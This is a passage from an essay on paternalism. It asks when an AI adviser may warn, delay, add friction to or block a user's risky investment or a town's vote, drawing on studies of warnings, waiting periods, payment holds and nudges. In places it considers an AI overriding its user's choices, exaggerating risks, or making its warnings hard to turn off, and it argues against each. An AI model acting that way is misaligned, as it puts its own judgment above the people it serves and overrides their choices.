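Ana is better off in both cases if the AI can't block. The AI agrees only if it is bolder than she is. An AI that worries about her savings is probably more cautious than she is, so it would prefer to keep the power to block. Hanson's argument for self-restraint therefore doesn't apply to such an AI, and somebody else would have to impose the limit. Hanson suggested a constitutional rule against product bans, like the American protection of the press.

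After about a dozen attempts with other assumptions, Hanson found an exception to his result. In a case where most products are of very low quality, consumers do better if the regulator can ban products. If nearly every venture that tempted Ana were a fraud, she might likewise be better off with an AI that could stop her.

People can also make mistakes by treating permission as endorsement. In Econlib's *Robin, Radon, and Regulation*, the economist Bryan Caplan recalls deciding whether his new house should have a vent for radon, a radioactive gas. He reasoned that if even the Environmental Protection Agency left it up to him, the risk must be tiny, so he declined the vent. He later read that radon was among the most dangerous indoor pollutants and wished he had paid for it. The town's residents could make the same mistake by voting to remove the flood defences because they assume the AI would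 never let them do anything disastrous.

Consumers might learn less from a tax than from a ban. Wickelgren's *Optimal privacy regulation when consumers make inferences from regulatory policy* considers products that may expose people's private data, and whose harmfulness consumers can discover only with some effort. Wickelgren assumes that consumers learn something from bans and nothing from taxes, since governments tax things for many reasons and sellers include the tax in the price. If the worst products are banned, consumers can then infer that the rest are safer, which can save them the effort of investigating. On that assumption a ban is sometimes better than a tax, though not when investigating takes very little effort. Without that assumption, a well-chosen tax ought to do at least as well as a ban, because a ban can be seen as an infinitely high tax.

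The difference between bans and taxes is an assumption of the model, and it would mostly disappear if an AI could tell Ana exactly why it was charging her. The AI could also make it easier for her to find out, and Wickelgren's case for a ban fails when finding out is easy.

### An adviser with a track record

Cheap talk models assume that the adviser can neither prove its claims nor commit to honesty. Wolitzky contrasts them with models in which the adviser can commit to a rule for what to disclose, or can show evidence that it could not have produced if its claim were false. An AI could come close to doing both. It could show Ana the venture's accounts next to the bank statements that contradict them. It could also publish every forecast it makes, so that she or an auditor could check whether ventures given a 90% chance of failure had failed about nine times in ten. If it habitually added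 0.1 to the probability of failure, they could see this in the record. The AI would then face consequences for exaggerating, unlike regulators whose labels voters forget.

With a believable figure, Ana can match her caution to the true danger, so the AI has less reason to step in. In the example above, the share of cases the AI would want to block falls from 44% to 20%, but not to zero, because the two still disagree about how careful to be.

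However, a record of past forecasts has gaps. The venture will succeed or fail whether or not Ana invests, so anyone can check that forecast later. But if the town keeps its defences because of the warning, nobody will learn whether it would have flooded without them. Even many accurate forecasts about small matters are weak evidence that the AI will be accurate about a rare, very serious one, where it has the most reason to exaggerate. The record also doesn't show which true facts the AI left out.

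It can't guarantee that recommendations are sound either. The AI may be right about the odds and still want more caution than Ana does, because b is a difference in what they value. It should therefore give her the forecast first and then its recommendation, labelled as an opinion. She can then accept the forecast and ignore the opinion. If it tells her only "don't do it", she can't tell how much of that advice comes from the forecast and how much from the AI's own preferences.

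Even advice that people believe may not change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic, and the chatbots offered more facts and reasons. Donations did not differ between the groups. A donation depends largely on what people care about, so better facts may have had little effect. Ana's choice depends more on facts, but if she already knows the odds, advice could fail to change her choice too.

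### What warnings do in practice

Some of the best evidence comes from cigarette packs. In a randomised trial that Noel Brewer and colleagues reported in 2016, adult smokers in North Carolina and California brought in eight days' worth of cigarettes every week for four weeks. The researchers put pictorial warnings on the top half of the front and back of some participants' packs and text-only warnings on the side of the others', according to *Social Interactions as a Source of Information about E-Cigarettes*, which draws on the same trial. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a systematic review, reports that smokers with the pictures were more likely to try to quit during the trial, thought more about the harms, and more often went without a cigarette they had been about to smoke.

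The pictures were larger and more prominent than the text, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the images. In a 2019 paper covering 2,149 smokers, Brewer's group found that the pictures drew more attention, stronger reactions and more conversation, but changed almost none of the smokers' beliefs or attitudes. Most smokers presumably knew the risks already. If so, the pictures alarmed people more than they informed them, and the alarm led some to try to quit.

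A later trial was less encouraging. Strong, Pierce and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers' Cognitions*, studied daily smokers who were not ready to quit. For three months, some of them used packs with photographs of a gangrenous foot, a newborn baby and a hole in a throat. The packs made them think more about quitting, but they did not quit more often or smoke less than the others. The two trials may disagree less than they seem to, because attempts to quit often fail.

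Warnings also often lose some of their effect over time, though not always. The review describes a study of more than 4,000 smokers in each of several countries, which found that both graphic and text warnings became less effective, though Canada's kept their effect better than Britain's. Another study found that smokers' negative feelings about graphic warnings weakened in Mexico but grew in Australia.

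Warnings that appear everywhere cause a different kind of fatigue. Robinson and colleagues compare them to a single alarm for "wolf or puppy", which people soon ignore because puppies are far more common. Their main example is California's Proposition 65, a 1986 law that requires warnings about chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. By 2018 the list had more than 800 chemicals. A product needs a cancer warning if a lifetime of exposure carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of cancer, and the risk from smoking is over 10,000 times greater.

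Before such warnings became familiar, people took them too seriously. In an Illinois survey that Viscusi published in 1988, participants imagined the Proposition 65 wording on a product such as breakfast cereal. Sixty-nine per cent thought it implied the same risk as the 1966 cigarette warning, and 35% put the risk between that of one and five packs of cigarettes. A single label for every danger thus misleads people, because it frightens those who notice it and leads the rest to stop looking. The law also exempts natural carcinogens in food, such as the aflatoxins in peanuts, so a product without a warning may be no safer than one with it.

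Even a well-targeted warning can have unintended effects. In 2001 the FDA advised women of childbearing age to avoid certain high-mercury fish, while telling them that fish in general was good for them. Households at risk cut back on all fish. Robinson and colleagues cite an estimate that each household lost health worth about $30 as a result, whereas switching to low-mercury fish would have produced a gain of $587. In 2017 federal agencies issued a simple chart of which fish to eat and how often.

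An AI that knows Ana could avoid much of this by keeping its strongest warnings for the few decisions that deserve them, saying how large each risk is and telling her what to do instead. But if it warned her about every takeaway and late night, she would have good reason to stop listening before it mentioned the venture.

### Reminders in chatbots

Lawmakers have begun to require AI systems to give warnings, starting with companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. A New York law that took effect in November 2025 requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break.

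The reminder "This is an AI" states a fact, whereas "take a break" is a recommendation. That fact matters a great deal to someone who believes they are talking to a person, but most users of a companion app presumably know they aren't, so they learn nothing from the reminder. It could still help them by interrupting a long session, but then it works as friction, and different wording might work just as well. It could also make a lonely user who knows her companion is software feel worse each time she sees it, much as some smokers keep smoking after a warning but enjoy it less.

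The cigarette studies give some reason to expect that an identical message every three hours will become less effective, though this may happen faster or slower with a message on a screen than with a picture on a pack. A fixed timer also shows the message regardless of what the user is saying. If she asks the chatbot whether it missed her while she was at work, it could plainly answer that it is a program and was not waiting for her, which she may need to know at that moment.

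## Delay and cooling-off periods

Ana may hear the warning, believe it and order the transfer anyway. The AI could then make her wait. A cooling-off period gives her no new facts and seems only to delay the transfer by a few days.

Some American states make handgun buyers wait days between paying for a gun and collecting it. Other laws let a contract take effect at once but give the buyer a right to withdraw, so a homeowner who orders a new roof on Monday can cancel it on Thursday. People can also request a delay in advance, for example by telling their bank to hold any payment above 10,000 for a week.

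A right to withdraw and a wait that ends only with confirmation differ in what happens if the person does nothing. If Ana falls ill just after ordering the transfer, her money stays in the venture if she has only a right to withdraw, but stays in her account if the transfer waits for her to confirm it.

### Why a few days might change a decision

Waiting can help when a passing emotion drives the choice. In *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) write that "visceral" states such as anger and suicidal impulses can push people to act against their longer-term interests but tend to pass. They cite a finding that domestic violence rises by 10% when the local American football team suffers an upset defeat.

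People in a strong mood also tend to expect their tastes to stay as they are, a mistake that economists call projection bias. In a simple model, someone predicts how much she will value a thing by mixing its true future value with its value to her now:

predicted value = (1 − α) × future value + α × present value

If α is 0, Ana predicts her future feelings perfectly, and if it is 1, she assumes that she will always feel as she does today. Suppose that after an evening with the venture's founder, she feels that a stake is worth 100 to her, though in an ordinary week she would put it at 20. With α at 0.5, she predicts 60, halfway between the two. If she needs at least 50 to justify the risk, she invests if she decides that evening. If she decides three days later, when her enthusiasm has faded, she predicts 20 and doesn't invest.

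Present bias is a different error, and waiting does less to correct it. Someone with present bias gives extra weight to whatever happens now. The usual model multiplies all later gains and losses by a factor β below 1. Suppose that Ana's β is 0.7, and that sending the money brings her an immediate thrill worth 10 and later losses worth 12.

- **On Monday, about sending it on Monday:** 10 − 0.7 × 12 = 1.6, so she sends it.
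- **On Monday, about sending it on Thursday:** 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 12 = −1.4, so she would rather not.

But on Thursday the thrill is immediate again, the sum is back to 1.6, and she sends the money. So making her wait three days and then asking her again would achieve nothing. The AI could ask her on Monday whether she wants to send the money on Thursday and hold her to her answer, but then she could not change her mind.

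A right to withdraw avoids this problem, because she has already had the thrill by the time she reconsiders. Cancelling spares her later costs that feel like 8.4, so she is willing to make an effort worth 2 to do it. But she will probably put it off, because the effort feels like 2 today and only 1.4 if she leaves it until tomorrow. She therefore waits until the last day, and if she is busy that afternoon, she can miss the deadline and lose the right.

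Many early American cooling-off laws dealt with pressure from other people. Sovern (2014) recounts in *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* that their supporters worried about door-to-door salesmen. A salesman is harder to get away from at home than in a shop, and the customer may feel she has to be polite to a guest. A cooling-off period gives her time to think after he has left. A wait would help Ana in the same way if the founder had been pressing her to sign, provided he didn't keep pressing her during it.

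### Does a settled choice survive three days?

Soft paternalists have a neat argument for delay:

1. It is permissible to interfere briefly to make sure that a choice is voluntary.
2. A choice that does not survive three days was never settled.
3. A three-day wait shows which choices survive, and lets those go ahead.
4. So the wait serves the person's own will.

The argument is appealing because the AI only has to find out whether Ana means to go ahead, not judge whether the venture is any good. The onlooker at Mill's bridge likewise holds the man just long enough to ask whether he means to cross.

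The second premise is too strong. A woman who has resolved to leave a violent partner may lose her nerve on the second day, and nobody would conclude that her fear was more truly hers than her resolve. A change of mind can come from a mood, a new fact, or pressure from a relative who heard the news. The AI would need to know why she changed her mind to judge whether the later decision is the better guide to what she wants.

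Delay is also harder to justify for competent people who have already reflected. If Ana has studied the venture for two years, she passed the three-day test long ago, and a further wait insults her and gives the AI no new information. The British committee that suggested the first cooling-off law felt some of this discomfort. In its 1962 report, which Sovern quotes, it called the idea that responsible adults should not be free to strike a bargain on the spot "novel and not inherently attractive". A statute has to start the waiting period at the signature for everybody, but an AI that had watched Ana deliberate could count the time she had already spent.

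A fair test of whether Ana's choices are settled would also delay cautious choices, not only bold ones. She might order the AI to sell all her investments in a panic about the news, or turn down a sound venture on a gloomy afternoon. If the AI delays her only when she is being bolder than it would like, it is just making the choices it dislikes harder to carry out.

### A hundred people like Ana

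The third premise depends on people still being able to act on their choice after the wait, but some options expire. Suppose 100 people like Ana each order the same kind of transfer, and the AI holds each one for three days and then asks whether to proceed. Seventy-five say yes and invest, twenty change their minds and cancel, and five still want to invest but can't because their ventures closed to new money during the wait.

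The 20 could have gone ahead and chose not to, so the outcome depended on their decision, as it did for the 75. The AI in effect overrode the other five, because once the wait began, they could not have joined the venture whatever they decided.

The AI can tell the groups apart only by asking people what they still wanted when the wait ended. A count of the transfers that did not happen gives 25 successes and shows no difference between the groups. By the welfare figures, the wait did those who missed the deadline as much good as it did the rest, because at a 90% chance of total loss, four or five of them would have lost everything.

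The AI may also know the closing dates in advance. If Ana's venture closes tomorrow, a three-day wait blocks her investment, and an AI that knows this can't call the wait a delay. It could ask the founder to hold her place, shorten the wait, or let the transfer go through with a right to withdraw. But swindlers invent deadlines to stop their victims thinking, so the AI would have to check that a deadline was real before waiving the wait.

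A right to withdraw would help those five but leave some of the others worse off. All 100 would invest at once, and perhaps eight of the 20 who came to regret it would never get round to cancelling. Their agency would be intact, since they could have cancelled, but they would have lost money they no longer wanted to risk. Which design is better depends on how common real deadlines are and how many people use a right to cancel.

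### Waiting for a gun

The best-known evidence that waiting saves lives comes from American gun laws. Luca and colleagues studied every change to state handgun waiting periods between 1970 and 2014. They compared changes in gun deaths in states that adopted a wait, typically two to seven days, with changes in other states over the same years. They adjusted for poverty, alcohol consumption and other factors, and estimate that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17%, or roughly 36 deaths a year in an average state.

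States that adopt waiting periods may differ from other states in ways that statistics can't capture, so "Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths" also examines a case in which Congress imposed the wait. From February 1994 to November 1998, the Brady Act required a five-day wait for handgun purchases, which was new to 19 states. The estimated reduction in gun homicides was again 17%, and the waits had no significant effect on homicides by other means. Over the whole study period, the estimated reduction in gun suicides was 7–11%, but that result did not hold up when the model included a separate long-run trend for each state.

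Later work puts the homicide figure in doubt. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effects of six kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they began. For waiting periods, its central estimates are 1% fewer gun homicides and 2% fewer gun suicides. The 95% range for homicides runs from 13% fewer to 14% more, which excludes a fall of 17%.

Most studies find that waiting periods for gun purchases reduce suicide, but their estimates of the reduction vary. ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*, a summary from an American data archive, describes a 2025 paper by Grace Arnold and M. B. Priestley that found about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from the relevant state borders, presumably because people closer to the border can buy a gun in a state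 with no wait.

Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026), in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S*, find a larger fall of 12%, using county records from 1959 to 2019. Longer waits went with larger falls, as one would expect if suicidal crises pass with time. But when states repealed their waits, suicides without a gun rose by 12.6%, while suicides with one rose by only 4.5%. A law about buying guns should hardly have that effect, so other changes in those states may explain part of the result. Hadah and colleagues also say that the effect of adopting a wait may include that of other policies introduced around the same time.

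Even a reliable count of deaths would not show how many buyers had changed their minds. Luca and colleagues suggest that a wait may let anger pass, but also that it may only delay the gun until the opportunity to use it has passed. If a man collects his pistol after his intended victim has left town, the law has protected the victim even though the man has not reconsidered. His case is therefore not evidence of whether a wait would help Ana decide.

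Suicide is a closer comparison, and probably the best case for delay. The impulse is often brief, the act is final, and someone who survives the week can still decide about everything else in her life. Ana's enthusiasm for the venture, by contrast, could last for months. Waiting periods for guns can also last too long, since a woman who wants a pistol because a former partner is threatening her tonight cannot use one she collects next week.

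### Rights that few people use

In 2010 Sovern's assistants phoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, that seemed to be subject to cooling-off rules. Two hundred agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those gave customers written notice of their right to cancel, typically within three days. Of the businesses that gave notice, 35% said buyers never cancelled in time, 29% said fewer than 1% did, and only 3% said at least 10% did.

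The response rate was low and sellers may misremember, but earlier surveys found much the same. In 1981 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had introduced a three-day right to cancel door-to-door sales, sponsored a survey of more than 1,400 consumers. None of those who had bought something covered by the rule reported using this right. Most were content, and only 28 said they were less than very satisfied. Another reason was that 82% did not receive the goods until after the three days had passed.

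That last figure suggests that a short wait can't protect people from problems that appear later. Three days may be enough for a buyer to recover from a sales pitch, but she can't find out that a new roof leaks until it has been built. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Consumers rarely use the right to cancel a contract* (2014) reports Sovern's view that people often realise they want to cancel only when it is too late. Ana's venture might take two years to fail. A three-day right to withdraw would protect her from the founder's charm, but not from the risk that the venture fails, unless the AI used those days to show her something new, such as the bank statements that contradict the accounts.

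How buyers learn of their right to cancel seems to matter. Among sellers who relied on the written notice alone, 53% said buyers never cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right aloud. Sellers who mention it may differ in other ways, but telling buyers aloud could plausibly lead to more cancellations, because many people don't read contracts and a seller who brings up cancelling makes it feel acceptable.

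Asking people directly may do even more. Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports Australian research in which customers with a cooling-off period did not change their minds, even when they considered the alternative better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them and asked whether they still wanted to opt in. The AI could easily ask Ana that question on the third day, but it would have to decide what to do if she didn't reply.

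The right to cancel may be useful even if few buyers use it. In Marketplace's *Cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern says that sellers may be offering better deals because buyers could back out, or that the right may not be doing any good. In his survey, more than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about the right's cost said that it had cost them little or nothing.

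*Cooling off periods in franchise contracts* (2017) argues that cooling-off laws have lasted because the justification for them changed. Governments' legal and economic advisers gradually stopped defending the laws as consumer protection and began defending them as a remedy for people's own biases. If that is right, the laws' survival is poor evidence that they work. The newer justification is also more paternalistic, because it locates the problem in the buyer's judgement rather than the seller's conduct.

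### When the wait becomes an obstacle

In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992, overturned in 2022), the US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour waiting period for abortions. It reasoned that the wait helped make the decision well considered, and that it "may delay, but does not prohibit" abortions. This closely matches the soft-paternalist argument. Some supporters of such laws also want to protect the fetus, which is not a paternalistic aim, but researchers can test the Court's claim that waiting makes decisions more careful.

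In 2015 Tennessee began to require women to see a physician in person for counselling and then wait at least 48 hours. Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2019), in *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, compared abortions among Tennessee residents with those in states whose rules had not changed. They estimate that the law raised the share that took place in the second trimester by 48–73%. The number of abortions may also have fallen, though the evidence for that was weaker. (Lindo had earlier been an expert witness in litigation over the law, as the paper discloses.)

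A two-day waiting period can delay an abortion by weeks if a woman has to find a second appointment, arrange childcare and take more time off work. Later abortions carry greater medical risks and often cost more. Lindo and Pineda-Torres calculate that the requirement could raise the cost by as much as $929 for some women. They also cite a Utah survey in which 47% of women who had an abortion under the state's rules reported harm from lost wages, and 33% had to tell someone they would not otherwise have told.

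Tennessee required women seeking an abortion both to wait and to make an extra trip, so its results don't show which requirement mattered. Myers (2021), in *Cooling off or Burdened?*, separates the two by comparing states since 1992. Some states let women receive counselling remotely, so they waited but made only one trip, while others required two trips. Two-trip laws reduced abortions by 8.9%, increased births by 1.5% and increased second-trimester abortions by 19.1%. One-trip laws had no substantial effect on abortions or births.

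If time to reflect had changed many minds, abortions should have fallen noticeably under both kinds of law. Myers also finds that two-trip laws had larger effects in counties far from a provider and in those with high poverty or unemployment. Distance and poverty make a journey harder, but they give no obvious reason to reconsider. She concludes that the laws worked as a burden rather than a cooling-off period. Most of the women behind the 8.9% seem to resemble the five investors who missed the deadline, rather than the 20 who reconsidered.

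An AI that imposes a waiting period should not add other obstacles to it. If Ana has to travel two hours to a branch on the third day to release her money and she stays at home, the AI will not know whether she changed her mind or was put off by the trip.

### Holding a suspicious payment

British banks now have a power close to what the AI would be doing to Ana. *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (Evans and Patel, 2024) explains that, under the earlier rules, a bank could warn a customer that someone might be defrauding her but generally had to carry out a valid instruction. Criminals exploited this by tricking people into sending the money themselves.

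Since 30 October 2024, a bank may hold an outgoing payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The maximum hold is four business days, according to guidance from the FCA, the UK financial regulator. The bank must form its suspicion by the end of the first day after the order, according to FIN's *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024). It may hold the money only as long as it needs to decide whether to make the payment, and it must tell the customer about the delay in the way the rules set out.

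These limits suit Ana's case well because they allow a hold only when there is evidence of deception. If the venture's accounts are false, somebody is deceiving her, and she hasn't yet made the choice she thinks she is making. A hold gives the AI time to show her that. If the accounts are honest, a bank bound by these rules would have to release her money, even if the odds were terrible.

The delay, however, is mainly for the bank to make enquiries rather than for the customer to reflect. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* says that banks may need time to contact the customer or other relevant parties. The bank then decides whether to pay. It may refuse even when a victim who trusts the fraudster completely insists on the payment, so the delay can end in an override. A soft paternalist would allow the refusal only while the victim remained deceived. But a bank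 can't always tell whether a customer is deceived or stubborn, and a better-informed AI would sometimes get it wrong too.

### Waits that people ask for

Ana could avoid much of this trouble by asking for the wait herself. Philosophers call such arrangements Ulysses contracts, after the hero who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Some psychiatric patients, while they are well, ask doctors to treat them in a later episode even if they refuse at the time. Gamblers in Great Britain can bar themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years through a scheme called GAMSTOP, and they can't end the exclusion early.

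A delay that Ana requests is not paternalistic when it begins, but it is harder to classify once she changes her mind. Suppose she requests it on Monday and wants to end it on Thursday. If she can't, the AI overrides her later decision to carry out her earlier one, and someone has to determine which decision represents her will.

Present bias is a reason to trust Ana's choice on Monday over her choice on Thursday. On Monday the thrill and its later drawbacks are both in the future, so she discounts them equally and compares them fairly, whereas on Thursday she gives the thrill too much weight. But Thursday's Ana knows what has happened since Monday, and she is the one who has to live with the result. Monday's Ana is also subject to projection bias. People who aren't tempted tend to underestimate how much they will later want something, so she may give up an opportunity without understanding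 how much it will mean to her.

It helps to ask whether the current situation is the one Ana foresaw. Ulysses predicted the song, what it would do to him and when it would end, so the crew learned nothing new from his pleading. If Ana said, "Hold me back for a week whenever a charming founder has just pitched to me," and one has, an AI that delays her is carrying out her plan. If she has instead spent six months examining this venture, or has inherited a fortune since she gave the instruction, the instruction doesn't clearly cover her case. An AI that stretched it to fit would be using her authority to enforce its own opinion.

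If someone signs a contract to restrict her own future choices and can withdraw her consent instantly, the contract will fail exactly when she needs it, but if she can never withdraw, she has handed over part of her life for good. Mill thought that people could not sell themselves into slavery, because the principle of freedom can't require that someone be free not to be free. A gambler who excludes himself from gambling for five years gives up far less, and only for a fixed time.

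A good compromise is to let her cancel the arrangement at any time, with the cancellation taking effect three days later. Present bias then has little effect. On Monday, cancelling in order to invest on Thursday is worth −1.4 to her, so she leaves the arrangement alone. On Thursday she would invest for the thrill if she could, but a cancellation would take effect too late. She can still act on a lasting change of mind. If better information convinces her that the later costs are only 8, cancelling on Monday is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.7 × 8 = 1.4, so she cancels. Like any other wait, though, the notice period can make her miss a deadline.

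### Delaying a whole town

The town's residents can't easily make a Ulysses contract, because the people it would bind may not be the people who agreed to it. But their vote to remove the flood defences raises the same question about second thoughts, and British constitutional law offers one way to deal with it.

Until 1911 the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament, could veto bills passed by the elected House of Commons. Conflict over this power reached a crisis in 1909, when the Lords blocked the government's budget, according to the Institute for Government. The Parliament Act of 1911 replaced the veto on most bills with a suspensive veto, a power to delay them for up to two years, and a second Act in 1949 cut this to one. UK Parliament's *Legislation affecting the House of Lords* states that the Lords can now delay most Commons bills for about a year, after which the Commons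 can reintroduce a bill in the next session and pass it without the Lords' consent.

An AI with a power of this kind could delay the demolition for a fixed period, publish its forecast and answer questions, then stand back if the residents voted for removal again. The second vote would settle the matter whether or not the AI had persuaded anyone. This works only if the AI cannot renew the delay and the residents control its length. The Lords are also a precedent here, because they could not protect their delaying power from the Commons, whose bills they were delaying. According to UK Parliament, they twice rejected the bill to shorten that power in 1948, but it became law the following year. The Hansard Society notes that the Commons used the 1911 Act to pass it.

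The Lords did keep a full veto over any bill that would extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years. Without that veto, a majority in the Commons could postpone the election at which voters might remove it. The exception protects people's ability to choose again and doesn't cover other decisions, however disastrous. By analogy, the AI might block a vote to abolish all future votes in the town, but it could only delay a vote to remove the flood defences.

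A suspensive veto can sometimes work as a full one. If an election comes before the year is up and the government loses, a delayed bill may never return. Likewise, the town might lose a demolition grant that expires in the spring, which would put the residents in the same position as the five investors. The Commons has overruled the Lords only four times since 1949, but the power may have more effect than that number suggests, because governments may prefer to amend a bill rather than wait a year for it. The residents might similarly end up bargaining with the AI over how much of the wall to keep.

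Delay also does little to protect the outvoted minority. During the wait they can campaign, buy insurance or move away, but if the majority votes the same way again, those who stayed lose their flood defences. Someone who thinks they have a right not to be flooded will find a suspensive veto too weak. For them, the reason to stop the demolition would be to prevent harm to others, and that reason would still hold however long the majority reflected.

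## Added effort and added cost

If Ana still wants to invest after a three-day wait, the AI could make the transfer harder or more expensive. Friction, such as a long form or a trip to a branch, takes effort or attention, while a fee takes money. Both make the venture less attractive, but she can still choose it. If the venture is worth 500 to her on balance and the form feels like a loss of 100, she will still invest if the fee is 300 but not if it is 450.

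A fee can be refunded by whoever receives it, but an hour spent on a form is lost. Fees weigh most on people who are short of money, and forms on people who are short of time, patience or reading skill. So neither reliably shows how much someone wants something. A mother of three may abandon an investment form halfway through even though she wants the investment more than a retired accountant who completes the form.

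### Friction and sludge

The economist Richard Thaler, who helped to invent the nudge, calls some friction "sludge". His examples in *Nudge, Not Sludge* (2018) include a newspaper that sold subscriptions online but made readers phone London to cancel.

Added effort is sludge if it benefits whoever imposes it and leaves the person who has to make it worse off, and protective friction if it benefits that person. The steps can be identical in both cases. A bank that asks three questions before a large withdrawal may protect a customer from fraud, but it also keeps her deposit for longer.

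One way to tell the difference is to check whether the bank also questions choices that would benefit it. It probably wants to protect the customer if it asks the same three questions before she puts a large sum into one of its own high-fee funds, and probably doesn't if she can deposit money with one tap but has to fill in a questionnaire to withdraw it.

An AI with no profits to protect may still have influence to protect. Suppose Ana can turn on its investment warnings with one tap but needs five screens and a password to turn them off. The screens keep her under its guidance whether or not the guidance is good. The AI might sincerely believe that the screens are for her benefit, but bank managers can believe the same about the hurdles they set for customers. Ana could reasonably insist that turning the warnings off be as easy as turning them on.

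### Defaults, confirmation steps and limits on quantity

A default can add very little friction. Ana can change it with a tap, but she has to notice it first, and people often take a default as a recommendation. Someone has to choose a default for her money, because something will happen to it if she does nothing. Leaving it in her account is better, because she can usually still invest tomorrow if she forgets today, whereas money that goes to the venture by default may never come back. The AI can decide this without judging the venture, because it only has to ask which mistake would be easier to undo.

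A confirmation step requires one more action. GitHub, a website where programmers store code, makes users type a project's name before deleting the project. Someone who meant to delete a different one will probably notice the mistake. A similar step would help Ana if she had added a zero by accident. But if she means to send 200,000, typing the amount again won't help her judge whether sending it is a good idea.

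Some confirmation steps also give people a chance to reconsider. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes an experiment in which Twitter identified draft posts that seemed offensive and asked some users whether they wanted to revise them before posting. Those users posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than users who saw no prompts, partly because they wrote fewer of them later on. The effect was small, but the prompts added little burden because users could still post the original unchanged. However, Twitter's idea of what was offensive determined who faced the extra step.

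Limits on quantity still let people buy a product, but only in small amounts at a time. In September 1998 the British government limited packs of paracetamol, a common painkiller that is dangerous in overdose, to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Many people who had survived an overdose had told researchers that they acted on impulse and used what was already in the house, and smaller packs would leave less there.

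*Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths* (Hawton, Bergen and colleagues, 2013) compared deaths after the law that reduced pack sizes with a projection of the earlier trend. *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research* (Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith, 2013) gives the detailed results. In England and Wales, paracetamol deaths with a suicide or open verdict were about 17 a quarter below the projection, which amounts to 765 fewer deaths in just over 11 years, a fall of 43%. On the more cautious assumption that deaths would not have risen without the law, the fall was 36%.

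How much of this the law caused is less certain. Deaths from other drug poisonings also fell, by 25%, though without the sudden drop that paracetamol deaths showed when the law began. Adjusting for that wider fall made little difference to the estimate. But manufacturers had started to change their packaging nine months before the law began, and when the researchers dated the change from then, the sudden drop disappeared and only a downward trend remained. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* had already examined the first six years. Deaths fell from an average of 212 a year to 154, but Buckley and Gunnell (2007) report in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?* that the study found little evidence that the regulations caused the fall.

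The law does not seem to have made overdoses rarer. Non-fatal paracetamol overdoses at an Oxford hospital averaged 567 a year before the law and 602 a year afterwards. Earlier work by the researchers who reported these figures found that people took fewer tablets. *A comprehensive overview of paracetamol poisoning admissions and long-term outcomes*, an Australian study, supports smaller packs as protection against impulsive overdoses, but concludes that they are unlikely to affect whether people overdose again. So if the British law saved lives, it probably did so by making overdoses less deadly, without changing what people decided to do in a crisis.

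The pack limit hardly restricts most customers, because people with headaches rarely want more than a small pack. A limit on Ana's investment would restrict her more, because she wants to invest everything she has.

### The dispute over nudges

Researchers disagree about how well nudges such as defaults, prompts and reminders work. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) pooled 447 results from 212 publications. They expressed each effect in standard deviations (d) so that they could compare studies of food with studies of savings. The average effect was 0.43, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 67th.

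Studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, so an average of published results tends to be too high. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined several statistical models of this bias. Their corrected average effect was 0.04, or 0.11 when they used only the most precise result from each study. The table shows their estimates by type of nudge, before and after the correction.

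| Type of nudge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Changing the structure of the choice, as defaults do | 0.58 | 0.12 |

The evidence on structure remained inconclusive, with a range from 0 to 0.43. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) also concluded from the same data that the average effect was close to zero (*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*).

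Some nudges could still work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) notes that both corrections imply wide variation between nudges. If true effects have a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.3, as in Maier and colleagues' model, about 30% of nudges have an effect above 0.2, and about 21% backfire by more than 0.2. Yet 91% of the results in the pool are positive. If true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean, as the models assume, many failures must have gone unpublished. Alternatively, few nudges may backfire, while most do very little and some work well. The data alone can't settle which explanation is right.

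Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, doubt that averaging the effects of such different interventions is meaningful. The largest food effect in the pool, a d of 3.08, comes from a study in which a cafeteria served bigger portions of pasta and customers ate more of it. The pool also includes text messages that reminded teenagers to go to bed.

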